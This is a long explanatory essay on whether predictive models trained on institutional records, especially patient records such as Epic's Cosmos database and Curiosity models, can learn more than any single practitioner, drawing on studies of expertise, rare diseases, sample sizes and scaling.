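# When training on institutional records gives an AI model expertise no single practitioner could acquire

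## What a career teaches and what institutional records contain

Institutional records are the patient charts, court filings, tax returns and delivery logs that hospitals, courts, tax authorities and logistics companies keep as part of their ordinary work. A machine learning program can train a predictive model on these records by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it can predict one part of a record from the rest, such as a patient's later illness from earlier blood tests. Training can cover every case on file, while a practitioner, such as a doctor, lawyer, tax inspector or dispatcher, sees a small fraction of them. Many researchers and company leaders infer that a model trained on millions of cases should judge better than a person who has seen thousands.

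Isaac Kohane, who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Tapping the collective mind* (2019) that a model can train on tens of millions of patient records, while no physician can see more than a few tens of thousands of patients in a career. He had just written a commentary with Alvin Rajkomar and Jeffrey Dean of Google, and the three thought "superhuman" performance possible where accuracy depends on spotting patterns across millions of samples. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a similar argument about radiologists in 2016. According to a paraphrase in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, because it could get much more experience.

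In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicting models "better than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline at diagnosis" within a couple of years. In October 2026 Microsoft said that its diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The study was peer-reviewed and made the comparison in controlled simulations, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The system coordinates general-purpose language models, so its score is weak evidence about training on hospital records.

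Critics dispute different steps in the inference. Rai (2017), a medical student at the time, argued that every patient brings some combination of history and conditions that no earlier dataset contains. Taken literally, this objection applies to doctors too, since none of them has met that combination either, and both doctors and models have to reason from partly similar cases. The objection is stronger where even those cases are few. Naked Capitalism's *AI’s Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025) objects instead that records can omit necessary information. If a dataset lists millions of dogs by age, weight and height only, a model will separate Chihuahuas from Great Danes perfectly but still confuse some Alaskan malamutes with Dobermans, because the two breeds overlap on all three measurements. Adding coat length to the data would help distinguish them, but adding another million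 dogs with the same three measurements would not.

Some of the doubt comes from people who like the technology. Kohane warned that "garbage in, garbage out" applies to medical records, and called the shortage of high-quality data from diverse populations the biggest barrier. Topol thinks large language models are not ready for broad medical use. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) concedes that AI is strong at diagnosis but argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

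### How practitioners learn

Practitioners learn from the cases they meet, from feedback on the outcomes, from colleagues and from texts. Colleagues and texts complicate Kohane's arithmetic, because a textbook chapter, for example, condenses thousands of cases that its reader never saw. A doctor who has treated twenty thousand patients therefore draws on the experience of far more.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. They cite an estimate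 that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, and the person must have the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker qualifies because good bets make money over time, even though single hands go wrong. Long-range political forecasting and picking individual stocks do not qualify. Kahneman and Klein place medicine among the fairly regular environments.

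A model needs regularity as much as a person does. If nothing in a tax return varies with fraud, a model can't learn to detect fraud even from a hundred million returns. Institutional records could make a real difference by supplying feedback that practitioners lack. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient died in another hospital four months later, but a linked record holds both the decision and the death, and a model can train on the pair. Such records can mislead a model, however, if a prediction helped cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease, so a model trained on that ward's charts would have learned that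 the hunches predicted typhoid very well.

Expertise also varies within a single profession. In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein summarise, James Shanteau found real expertise among accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, and poor performance among court judges, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared in both groups. Auditors may handle accounts receivable well but do much worse at spotting fraud.

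Doctors' quality of care often falls with their years in practice, which suggests that experience does not teach steadily. Choudhry and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic review*, collected 62 evaluations of that relationship. Performance fell on every outcome measured in 32 of them and on some outcomes in another 13. Thirteen found no association, and only one found that performance rose on every outcome.

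Later reviews are more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021) covered 63 evaluations published from June 2004 to November 2020. Of these, 27 found a positive or partly positive association between experience and quality, 22 found none and 14 found a negative or partly negative one. The clearest benefit was safer care, mainly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split across 17 observational studies of 7.3 million people. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, while in the three studies of non-surgical care, younger physicians' patients did somewhat better. The review rated seven of the studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias. The split fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since a surgeon often sees within hours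 or days whether an operation went wrong.

Age and years in practice are crude measures of how many cases a doctor has seen, because an older doctor also trained longer ago and may see fewer patients. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (2017), patients of older hospital doctors died more often than patients of younger doctors in the same hospital, but the difference vanished among doctors who treated many patients. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* (2006) counted cases directly and tested 263 Japanese internal medicine trainees, who had seen a median of 210 cases, on five written patient scenarios. Scores rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 cases and then levelled off. Five scenarios cannot test much beyond common problems, so the plateau may not apply to rare ones. For common problems, though, doctors seem to learn little more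 from the tens of thousands of patients they see after the first few hundred.

### Statistical rules against expert judgment

In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The experts were mostly clinical psychologists, and they forecast outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

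In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared practitioners' judgment with a fixed procedure for combining data, such as a weighted sum of test scores. Kahneman and Klein report that the procedure was more accurate in 63 studies and the practitioners in 8, with no difference in the other 65. On average, the procedures were only about 10% more accurate. They did especially well at predicting college grades, throat infections, suicide attempts and length of psychiatric hospital stays.

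Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whose category Goldberg knew independently. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It was based only on the clinician's own judgments, but it weighted the scales the same way every time, whereas the clinician might judge the same profile differently on different days.

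Kahneman and Klein attribute these results more to difficult environments than to incompetent experts. Statistical analysis can detect weak cues, and a formula will use them every time. People also find strong cues when feedback is quick, and as of 2009 Kahneman and Klein knew of no study in which clinicians had missed a highly valid cue that the algorithm used.

The results support the argument from millions of cases less than people sometimes suppose, because Goldberg's entire dataset held fewer patients than many clinicians see in a few years. The formulas did better than clinicians because they were consistent and weighted information sensibly, which took only a modest number of cases. The older literature doesn't establish whether millions of cases add a further advantage.

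### What the records hold

A model can learn only from what someone wrote down or a machine logged, and what gets recorded differs a good deal between fields. What the model learns also depends on whether its training target is an expert label, which records what a practitioner judged or decided, or an outcome label, which records what happened later. If a radiologist marks 80 of 1,000 chest scans as pneumonia, a model trained on those expert labels learns to reproduce the radiologist's judgments. If 60 of 1,000 patients sent home die within thirty days, a model trained on those outcome labels learns to distinguish the patients who died from the 940 who survived.

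| Field | Typical entries | An expert label | An outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Diagnosis codes, test results, prescriptions, scans, visit notes | The diagnosis a doctor entered | Death within thirty days |
| Law | Complaints, motions, names of judges and parties, written opinions | A lawyer's decision to appeal | The appeal court's ruling |
| Tax | Declared income and deductions, reports from employers and banks, past audits | An inspector's decision to audit | Unpaid tax that the audit found |
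| Logistics | Orders, addresses, scan times, vehicle positions | The route a dispatcher chose | Minutes late at the door |

The columns overlap. A diagnosis code records a doctor's opinion rather than an established fact about the patient. The Harvard Gazette article opens with an invented but realistic case in which a doctor takes a man's rash for a benign skin condition, a pathologist later reports a noncancerous lesion, and a second reading of the same slides finds invasive melanoma. A model trained on the earlier entries would learn the mistakes. A lawyer forecasting a case can treat the court's ruling as an outcome, but for a model meant to decide cases, the ruling is an expert label supplied by the judge. Tax inspectors find unpaid tax only in the returns they choose to audit, a problem researchers call selective labels.

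Pooling records adds more cases, as in Cosmos, a database that the software company Epic builds from the patient records of many hospitals, but it doesn't add what nobody recorded. In medicine, Rai's examples of unrecorded information include a patient's facial expression, family dynamics, and what the patient wants from treatment. A driver may know that the guard at one warehouse opens the gate late on Mondays, and a barrister may have noticed a witness hesitate. Such private information can make a practitioner with a few thousand cases better informed about the case at hand than a model trained on millions.

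Studies of such models often report two measures, AUC and calibration. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. If 10 of 100 patients die, pairing each of them with each of the 90 survivors gives 900 pairs. A model that gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 720 of those pairs has an AUC of 720/900, or 0.8. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 parcels a 10% chance of arriving late, about 20 should arrive late. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities leaves its ranking and AUC unchanged, but its forecasts then understate the risks by half. A tax authority can use the ranking alone to choose which returns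 to open first, but a patient deciding whether to risk an operation needs an accurate probability.

Errors in the labels affect both measures. If the labels are practitioners' verdicts, an AUC of 1 means that the model ranks cases exactly as those verdicts do, mistakes included, so an AUC measured against them can never show that the model is better than the practitioners.

### Three senses of "beyond a lifetime of practice"

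People who say that a model exceeds what any career could teach may mean that it covers more fields than one person could. It handles skin disease, heart disease and rare metabolic disorders each about as well as a competent specialist, and nobody has time to train in all of them. Microsoft's result fits this reading, since the doctors in the comparison were generalists and the cases were complex. A hospital that could send every patient to the right specialist might do as well as the model. Such a model would still be a large practical gain for places with few specialists, but the profession as a whole would already have the knowledge.

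A stronger meaning is that the model is more accurate than the best person. Showing this requires comparing the model with the strongest practitioners available on the same cases and scoring both against outcomes. Much of the evidence above lacks this comparison. Almost all of Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians they imitated, but a formula built from a mediocre clinician may not have beaten the best of the 29. Being among the best in a profession doesn't guarantee beating a formula either. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians can outperform novices and still be less accurate than a linear formula.

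The remaining meaning is that the model has found a pattern nobody knew. Topol gives possible examples. AI systems can estimate blood pressure, glucose control and the risk of heart and kidney disease from a photograph of the retina. From an ordinary electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, they can determine a patient's age and sex and detect anaemia. Clinicians had looked at such images for decades without seeing these signs. They look like the missed cues that Kahneman and Klein could not find in 2009. Topol adds that the findings need further validation before clinicians use them.

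The gap may be due as much to feedback as to the number of cases. Cardiologists had no reason to practise guessing a patient's sex from a heart tracing when the patient was in front of them, so they never got the feedback that would have taught them to do it. Conversely, practitioners sometimes recognise patterns that no record contains. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers identified a set of cues by taking them back through particular incidents. Some of the cues were absent from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Before the researchers asked, a model trained on the unit's charts could have learned these cues only if the nurses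 had happened to write them down.

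## How many cases it takes to learn rare and weak patterns

Some patterns are beyond what one person can learn because a career contains too few cases to show them. General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors patients usually see first, are a good example because researchers have counted their consultations. Rachamin, Meier and colleagues (2019), in *General practitioners’ consultation counts and associated factors in Swiss primary care*, used the electronic records of 245 Swiss GPs. The median full-time GP held 6,548 consultations in 2018, including phone calls and record reviews, with 1,442 different patients. British doctors retired at 59 on average in 2020/21, according to the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, so a GP who starts at about 30 works for roughly thirty years. At the Swiss median rate, that is about 196,000 consultations.

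The number of consultations a GP holds in a career varies widely by country. In *Health Alliance for prudent antibiotic prescribing in patients with respiratory tract infections*, which used data collected in 2008 and 2009, GPs' daily consultations ranged from 10 in Sweden to 40 in Spain. At 220 working days a year for thirty years, those rates amount to 66,000 and 264,000 consultations.

The number of different people is much smaller, because patients come back. England had 2,137 registered patients for each full-time GP in October 2026, according to the British Medical Association's *Pressures in general practice*. In the Netherlands, patients joining or leaving a practice make up 12% of its list each year (*Recently enlisted patients in general practice use more health care resources*), so about 6% of patients are new. With that turnover, an English GP would have about 6,000 different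 patients in thirty years. Hospital doctors, and GPs who also see their colleagues' patients, will meet more. The calculations below assume 20,000, which is generous for a GP.

### Rare diseases

A doctor who sees 20,000 people will meet, on average, 0.2 cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000. If patients arrive independently, the doctor's chance of ever seeing a case is 1 − e^−0.2, or 18%. For the GP with 6,000 patients, it is 6%. Specialists are more likely to see one because other doctors refer such patients to them. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cosmos, Epic's pooled database, held records of more than 300 million people in August 2025. It should contain about 3,000 people with the disease, and the 118 million patients whose records Epic used for training should include about 1,200.

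Most rare diseases are much rarer than that. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,585 diseases in the Orphanet database and found that 84.5% affect fewer than 1 person in a million. Cosmos would hold records of fewer than 300 people with any one of these. For 2,496 of the diseases, Orphanet had only reports of single cases, which add up to 85,680 worldwide, or about 34 per disease. A model would have very little to learn from even if every hospital's records were pooled.

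However, these extremely rare diseases account for few patients. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, which draws on the same database, puts them at under 1% of the country's rare-disease patients. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the burden to 149 diseases that each affect between 1 and 5 people in 10,000. A doctor with 20,000 patients would expect between 2 and 10 cases of each. The researchers also estimate that rare diseases together affect 3.5% to 5.9% of people, which would be 700 to 1,180 of that doctor's patients. Doctors therefore see many patients with rare diseases, but seldom enough with the same disease to learn how it usually starts.

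The same problem arises with more familiar diseases, such as cancer. The average British GP sees a new ovarian cancer once every five years (*Early diagnosis of symptomatic ovarian cancer in primary care in the UK*), or about six in a career. For nearly all of its symptoms, including bloating and abdominal pain, fewer than 1 in 100 patients with the symptom have cancer. From six cases scattered among hundreds of similar-looking patients, a GP can learn that the disease is easy to miss, but not which combination of symptoms should have raised suspicion. In an Australian interview study, *The complexity of diagnosing sarcoma in a timely manner*, one health professional thought most GPs would never see a sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue.

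### Weak signals

A weak signal takes many cases to detect even when the condition is common. Suppose that 1.0% of patients without some sign die within a year, against 1.2% of patients with it. To see how many patients would reveal the difference, take two groups of n people each, and let p be the average of the two risks and δ the gap between them. Chance makes the observed gap vary around δ with a standard error, or typical deviation, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, researchers accept a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which luck alone produces 5% of the time. A true gap of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time. To pass 80% of the time it must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, making 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

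n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

because 2 × 2.8² is 15.7. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommended that statisticians memorise the rule, and *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes it as widely adopted in academia and industry.

With risks of 1.0% and 1.2%, p is 0.011 and δ is 0.002, so each group needs about 43,500 people, with every outcome known. The two groups would have about 435 and 522 deaths. A doctor whose 20,000 patients split evenly between the groups would expect 100 deaths in one and 120 in the other, and would have only a 27% chance of detecting the difference with the same test. For about one in eleven such doctors, the patients with the sign would appear safer. Even these odds assume that the doctor keeps a perfect tally and hears about every death.

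Because δ is squared, small gaps take far more cases to detect than large ones. Telling 1.0% from 1.1% takes about 166,000 people per group, while telling 10% from 30% takes 64. A doctor can gather 64 cases of a common complaint fairly quickly, which fits the Japanese trainees whose scores levelled off after the first 100 to 200 cases. It also fits Kahneman and Klein's observation that clinicians had not missed any highly valid cue. Any signs that databases reveal and practitioners could not have found for themselves will mostly be weak or rare.

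Signs that are both weak and rare need the largest databases. If only 1 patient in 100 has the sign, the comparison group is so large that its risk is known almost exactly, so the 16 in the sample-size rule becomes 8. About 22,000 patients with the sign would then be enough, but finding them would take a database of more than two million people.

Searching through many possible signs raises the requirement again. A program that tests 1,000 useless signs at the usual threshold will accept about 50 of them. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to about 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the 16 to about 48 and the 43,500 to 130,000. But a predictive model can combine many weak signs, each too uncertain to prove alone, and still rank patients better than chance.

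### Combinations of features

Each yes-or-no feature, such as whether a patient smokes or has diabetes, doubles the number of possible kinds of patient. This limits what doctors can learn about combinations of features from their own cases, though they often defend their judgment by saying that they see the whole patient. Ten features make 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of patient. If all kinds were equally common, a doctor with 20,000 patients would see about 20 of each, and at a 1% risk of death most kinds would include no deaths. Cosmos would have about 290,000 patients of each kind. But with twenty features there are more than a million kinds, and Cosmos would have fewer than 300 patients of each. With thirty, there are more kinds than Cosmos has patients. Real models use far more features. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues,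 2024) started with 1,152.

So a model cannot learn each kind of patient separately, however large the database. It has to use what it learns from one kind of patient to make predictions about another. The simplest way is to give each feature a single weight and add up the weights. Ten features then need eleven numbers (ten weights and a baseline) instead of 1,024. The model estimates the weight for smoking from every smoker on file, whatever else is true of them. Rai's objection that each patient is a new combination is true, but the model can still make a prediction from weights it estimated on other patients.

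Sharing strength relies on an assumption that may be wrong. Two drugs may each be safe alone and dangerous together, and a model that only adds weights will miss this. Giving every pair of features its own weight would add only 45 numbers, but each is harder to learn because the evidence is divided among four groups of patients instead of two, and the noise from all four adds up. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting a single feature's effect of the same size. Large databases therefore have a real advantage, provided that the interactions exist and the records contain the relevant features.

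### Where more cases stop helping

Even when they do, each new case adds less than the one before. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Whole models tend to improve similarly. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted the accuracy of chest X-ray models with the curve AUC = α − βn^(−γ), where α is the ceiling, β sets the initial distance from it and γ sets how fast that distance closes. If γ were 0.5 and a model with 100 training cases stood 0.10 below its ceiling, increasing to 400 cases would raise its AUC by 0.05. Increasing from 1,600 to 6,400 would raise it by 0.0125, a quarter as much for sixteen times as many new cases. Waxler and colleagues also found power-law curves for patient histories.

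How soon the curve flattens depends on the task. When Wei and colleagues predicted which patients would leave four Oxfordshire hospitals within a day, extending the training data from 12 months to 24 raised the AUC by less than 1%. Adding more years of history for each patient can also stop helping. In *How Deep is the Signal?* (2026), a model predicting colorectal cancer from primary-care records improved from an AUC of 0.551 with two years of history to 0.590 with eighteen, but did not improve further with longer histories.

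The most thorough test of data volume comes from outside medicine. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, ran a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some teams could train on population registers covering 4 million people. The best model trained on the registers identified 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it picked had one. The model did clearly worse with training data the size of a small survey, but adding data beyond about 100,000 people improved it only marginally.

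A model trained on a survey with known outcomes for just 987 people did better than the register model when both made predictions for the same people. The survey had asked whether they intended to have children, which tax and housing records don't show. As in the dog-breed problem, adding more rows cannot make up for a missing measurement.

Chance also limits how accurate a model can be. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and concluded that even a model with all the relevant information would make errors. The best models still performed well below that limit, so chance explains only part of their poor performance. If a patient's risk really is 20%, more data can bring an estimate closer to 20% but cannot show whether that patient will have the outcome. Chance similarly limits a lawsuit forecast made before a judge is assigned.

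Large totals may also count the same information many times. Cosmos merges each patient's records from different hospitals, but its 16.3 billion encounters still come from about 300 million people, an average of about 54 each. If m readings from one person have a correlation of ρ, they are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent readings. With a correlation of 0.5, 54 blood pressure readings from one person give a model about as much information about the population's average as one reading from each of two people. Repeat visits are still useful for following how an illness develops, both in a database and in a GP's practice.

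Old cases can also become outdated. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of the model's use at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its calibration worsened far more, with the average error in its daily bed forecast rising from 2.7 to 10.6 beds at a hospital that admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the average error was 1.8 beds.

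Some records stay useful for longer. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017. The signs that a patient is dying probably change more slowly than a hospital's admission practices.

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text were worth about 50 megabytes of current text for predicting the next word. If records also lost half their value every seven years, an archive that grew by the same amount each year would be worth at most about ten years of current data, however far back it went. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) recommends sampling old data less often rather than throwing it away.

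That compromise is awkward for rare conditions, which have so few cases that researchers especially need the old ones. *Challenges of diagnosing rare cancers in primary care* (Moore, Abel and Mounce, 2024) discusses a sarcoma study that used nearly twenty years of records from a whole Australian state. The long period supplied enough patients, but recording practices and clinical policy may have changed during that time. Moore and colleagues expect the same shortage of cases to hamper prediction tools for rare cancers.

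### Learning from one case

A person can sometimes learn to recognise a rare pattern from a single case, or none. A medical student who learns that a certain tumour of the adrenal gland releases adrenaline can work out that it may cause attacks of sweating, a racing heart and high blood pressure. When a patient describes such attacks years later, the doctor can suspect the tumour without ever having seen one. A model trained only on coded records would have to find the connection by counting how often the codes for the tumour and the symptoms occur together. Language models also trained on textbooks can make the same inference as the student, but that knowledge doesn't come from the records.

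Medical teaching also favours common conditions. Moore and colleagues recall that medical schools tell students to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, and backache in an older person usually comes from muscles or joints rather than from myeloma, a blood cancer. Theory is also a poor guide to small differences in risk. Knowing how a drug works may suggest that it strains the heart, but rarely whether it raises the yearly risk of death from 1.0% to 1.2%. Theory can, however, identify that one question in advance, so that researchers need 43,500 patients per group to answer it rather than the 130,000 needed to search blindly through 1,000 possibilities.

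## Models trained on millions of patient histories

A patient-history model learns to predict the next event in a sequence of diagnoses, tests, drugs and visits, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Epic, which builds the Cosmos database, has trained such models on the records of 118 million patients. Seeing that many people would take 5,900 doctors, if each saw 20,000 and no two shared a patient. However, most published tests compare these models with other models, not doctors. They show how much a model can predict from records, which is only part of showing that it has expertise no doctor could acquire.

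### From medical events to a probability

Waxler and colleagues, who built Epic's first models, began by turning each record into a sequence of tokens, symbols from a fixed list of 7,105. An office visit becomes a start token, tokens for the department and the patient's complaint, then tokens for diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and procedures, and an end token. A test result takes two tokens, one for the name of the test and one for which tenth of all results the value falls in. Other tokens mark the time between events, from a few minutes to six months. The researchers left out doctors' notes, scans and blood pressure readings.

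The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots. At each point in a record, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Its loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 1.39 if p is 0.25 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the average loss. The record itself provides both expert labels, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and outcome labels, such as later test results.

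Suppose a hospital wants to know the chance that a 58-year-old woman with diabetes will be admitted within a year. In a toy model, she has a 10% chance of an emergency visit next, a 60% chance of an office visit, and a 30% chance of an uneventful year. Her chance of admission is 40% after the emergency visit and 5% after the office visit, so her total risk is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 7%.

A real model has thousands of possible tokens at every step and may need hundreds of steps to cover a year, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the possible futures. Instead, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats until the simulated year is over. If it does this 100 times and 7 of the simulated futures contain a hospital admission, the estimated probability of admission is 7%. Random sampling gives this estimate a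 standard error of √(0.07 × 0.93/100), or 2.6 percentage points, and running 400 simulations would halve it. Researchers can search the same simulated futures for strokes, kidney disease or the number of office visits. They call such predictions zero-shot, because nobody trained the model for the particular question.

In *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (Stanford HAI, 2026), three Stanford researchers warn against taking the percentages at face value. A model reports a 60% risk of readmission when the patient is readmitted in 60 of 100 simulated futures, but that is the patient's real risk only if the simulations are well calibrated. The researchers want developers to report calibration, accuracy on rare events, and how often simulations fail to finish.

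Unfinished simulations can distort the estimate. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic's newest model handles them. A simulation counts if it contains the event or reaches the end of the period, and the program discards the others after a few retries. If 7 of 100 simulations contain an admission, 73 finish without one and 20 never finish, the estimate becomes 7 out of 80, or 8.8%, even if none of the 20 would have led to an admission. The problem is worse for long forecasts and for patients with many recorded events.

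### Epic's Curiosity models and their scaling laws

Epic first called its models CoMET or Comet and now calls them Curiosity. The 118 million patients were adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, and their records from 2012 to April 2025 contained 115 billion events. Waxler and colleagues trained models with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters on records from 90% of the patients and held out the rest for testing.

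To choose how long to train each one, they first ran many smaller experiments with fixed amounts of computing. A larger model costs more to run on each token, so with a fixed budget it can train on fewer tokens, and some size gives the lowest loss. If C is the amount of computing, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D followed

N ∝ C^0.520 and D ∝ C^0.512

With ten times the computing, the best model therefore has about 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as many tokens. The exponents are close to those for ordinary text, but the ratio of roughly 1,000 training tokens per parameter was unusual. The training records held only about 136 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter model, which trained on 1.7 trillion, went through each patient's history about twelve times.

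When Nagarathnam and colleagues repeated the analysis for the newest model, they found almost the same exponents, 0.52 and 0.50, but a best ratio of only about 75 tokens per parameter. They attribute the lower ratio to better training settings, though they had also changed how records are converted into tokens. The earlier ratio of 1,000 therefore resulted at least partly from Epic's first training method and is not a fixed property of medical records. At the lower ratio, an institution with a limited archive can make good use of a larger model. One pass through Epic's current training data, 289 billion tokens, would suit a model of about 0.3 billion parameters at the old ratio and 3.9 billion at the new one.

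Lower loss is useful only if it improves clinical predictions. Waxler and colleagues found that it did. As loss fell, performance on a task followed an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Tasks were at different points on this curve, and most had not yet levelled off.

In a Japanese study, larger models were better at only some predictions. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) compares models of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, trained on claims from 2.3 million patients. Each was then adapted to four prediction tasks using at most 1,000 labelled patients. The larger models were better at predicting new diagnoses of high blood pressure and kidney disease, but predictions of which patients would start two common drugs stopped improving at 11 million parameters. The researchers suggest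 that this is because prescribing follows guidelines and depends more on recent information. If so, a fairly small model can learn to predict doctors' prescribing, but a larger one is better for predicting patients' health.

### Where Curiosity did better and worse than purpose-built models

Waxler and colleagues tested the Curiosity models on 78 tasks. For comparison, they trained regression models, decision-tree models and transformers separately for each task, using up to 5 million patient histories. The larger Curiosity models nearly always did better than the smaller ones, but even the largest did not always beat the best model trained for a single task.

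| Task | AUC of the 1-billion-parameter model against the best purpose-built model |
|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Higher, 0.770 against 0.717 |
| Outcomes after a new diabetes drug | Higher on most tasks |
| Outcomes after a change in blood pressure treatment | Equal or higher on 6 of 10 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | Higher on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of six diseases | Higher on 1 of 6 |
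| Heart disease and stroke after a change in cholesterol treatment | Lower on every task |

The small number of simulations may explain some of the poor results for first diagnoses. Epic ran only 60 per patient, and each of the six diagnoses occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients within two years. For a patient with a true risk of 1.5%, the chance that none of the 60 simulations contains the disease is 0.985^60, or 40%. The model would then estimate the patient's risk as zero, the same as for many patients at much lower risk, and could not rank this patient above them. Waxler and colleagues also suspect that more simulations would help. On another measure, which gives more weight to how many of the patients rated at highest risk develop the disease, the model did better than the comparison methods for all six diagnoses.

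The researchers could not explain the poor results after changes in cholesterol treatment. The model still ranked patients well by their risk of a chronic heart failure diagnosis within a year, with an AUC of 0.93, but a model trained directly on that outcome did better. A hospital that needs to predict only one such outcome and has enough past cases may gain nothing from a general patient-history model.

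In an experiment closer to a doctor's work, Waxler and colleagues took patients who would later receive one of nine diagnoses of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts and used the model to estimate their risk of all nine at several points in the year before diagnosis. In each group of patients with the same eventual diagnosis, the model flagged that diagnosis most often. It flagged many patients with slowly developing diseases, such as cancer, well before they were diagnosed. For acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, it did hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis. In a similar test on joint and immune diseases, it flagged most patients for osteoarthritis, whatever they turned out to have.

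A doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer orders tests before entering the diagnosis, and those orders appear in the record. A model that flags the cancer early might show expertise beyond a doctor's by noticing it first, or it might be picking up the doctor's own suspicion from the record. Waxler and colleagues say their analysis cannot distinguish between the two.

### What Epic has shown since opening access

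Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) announced in February that researchers in the Cosmos community would get access to the models that month. Outsiders can't buy access. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, users must be affiliated with a participating organisation and have its approval, which limits who can check the results independently.

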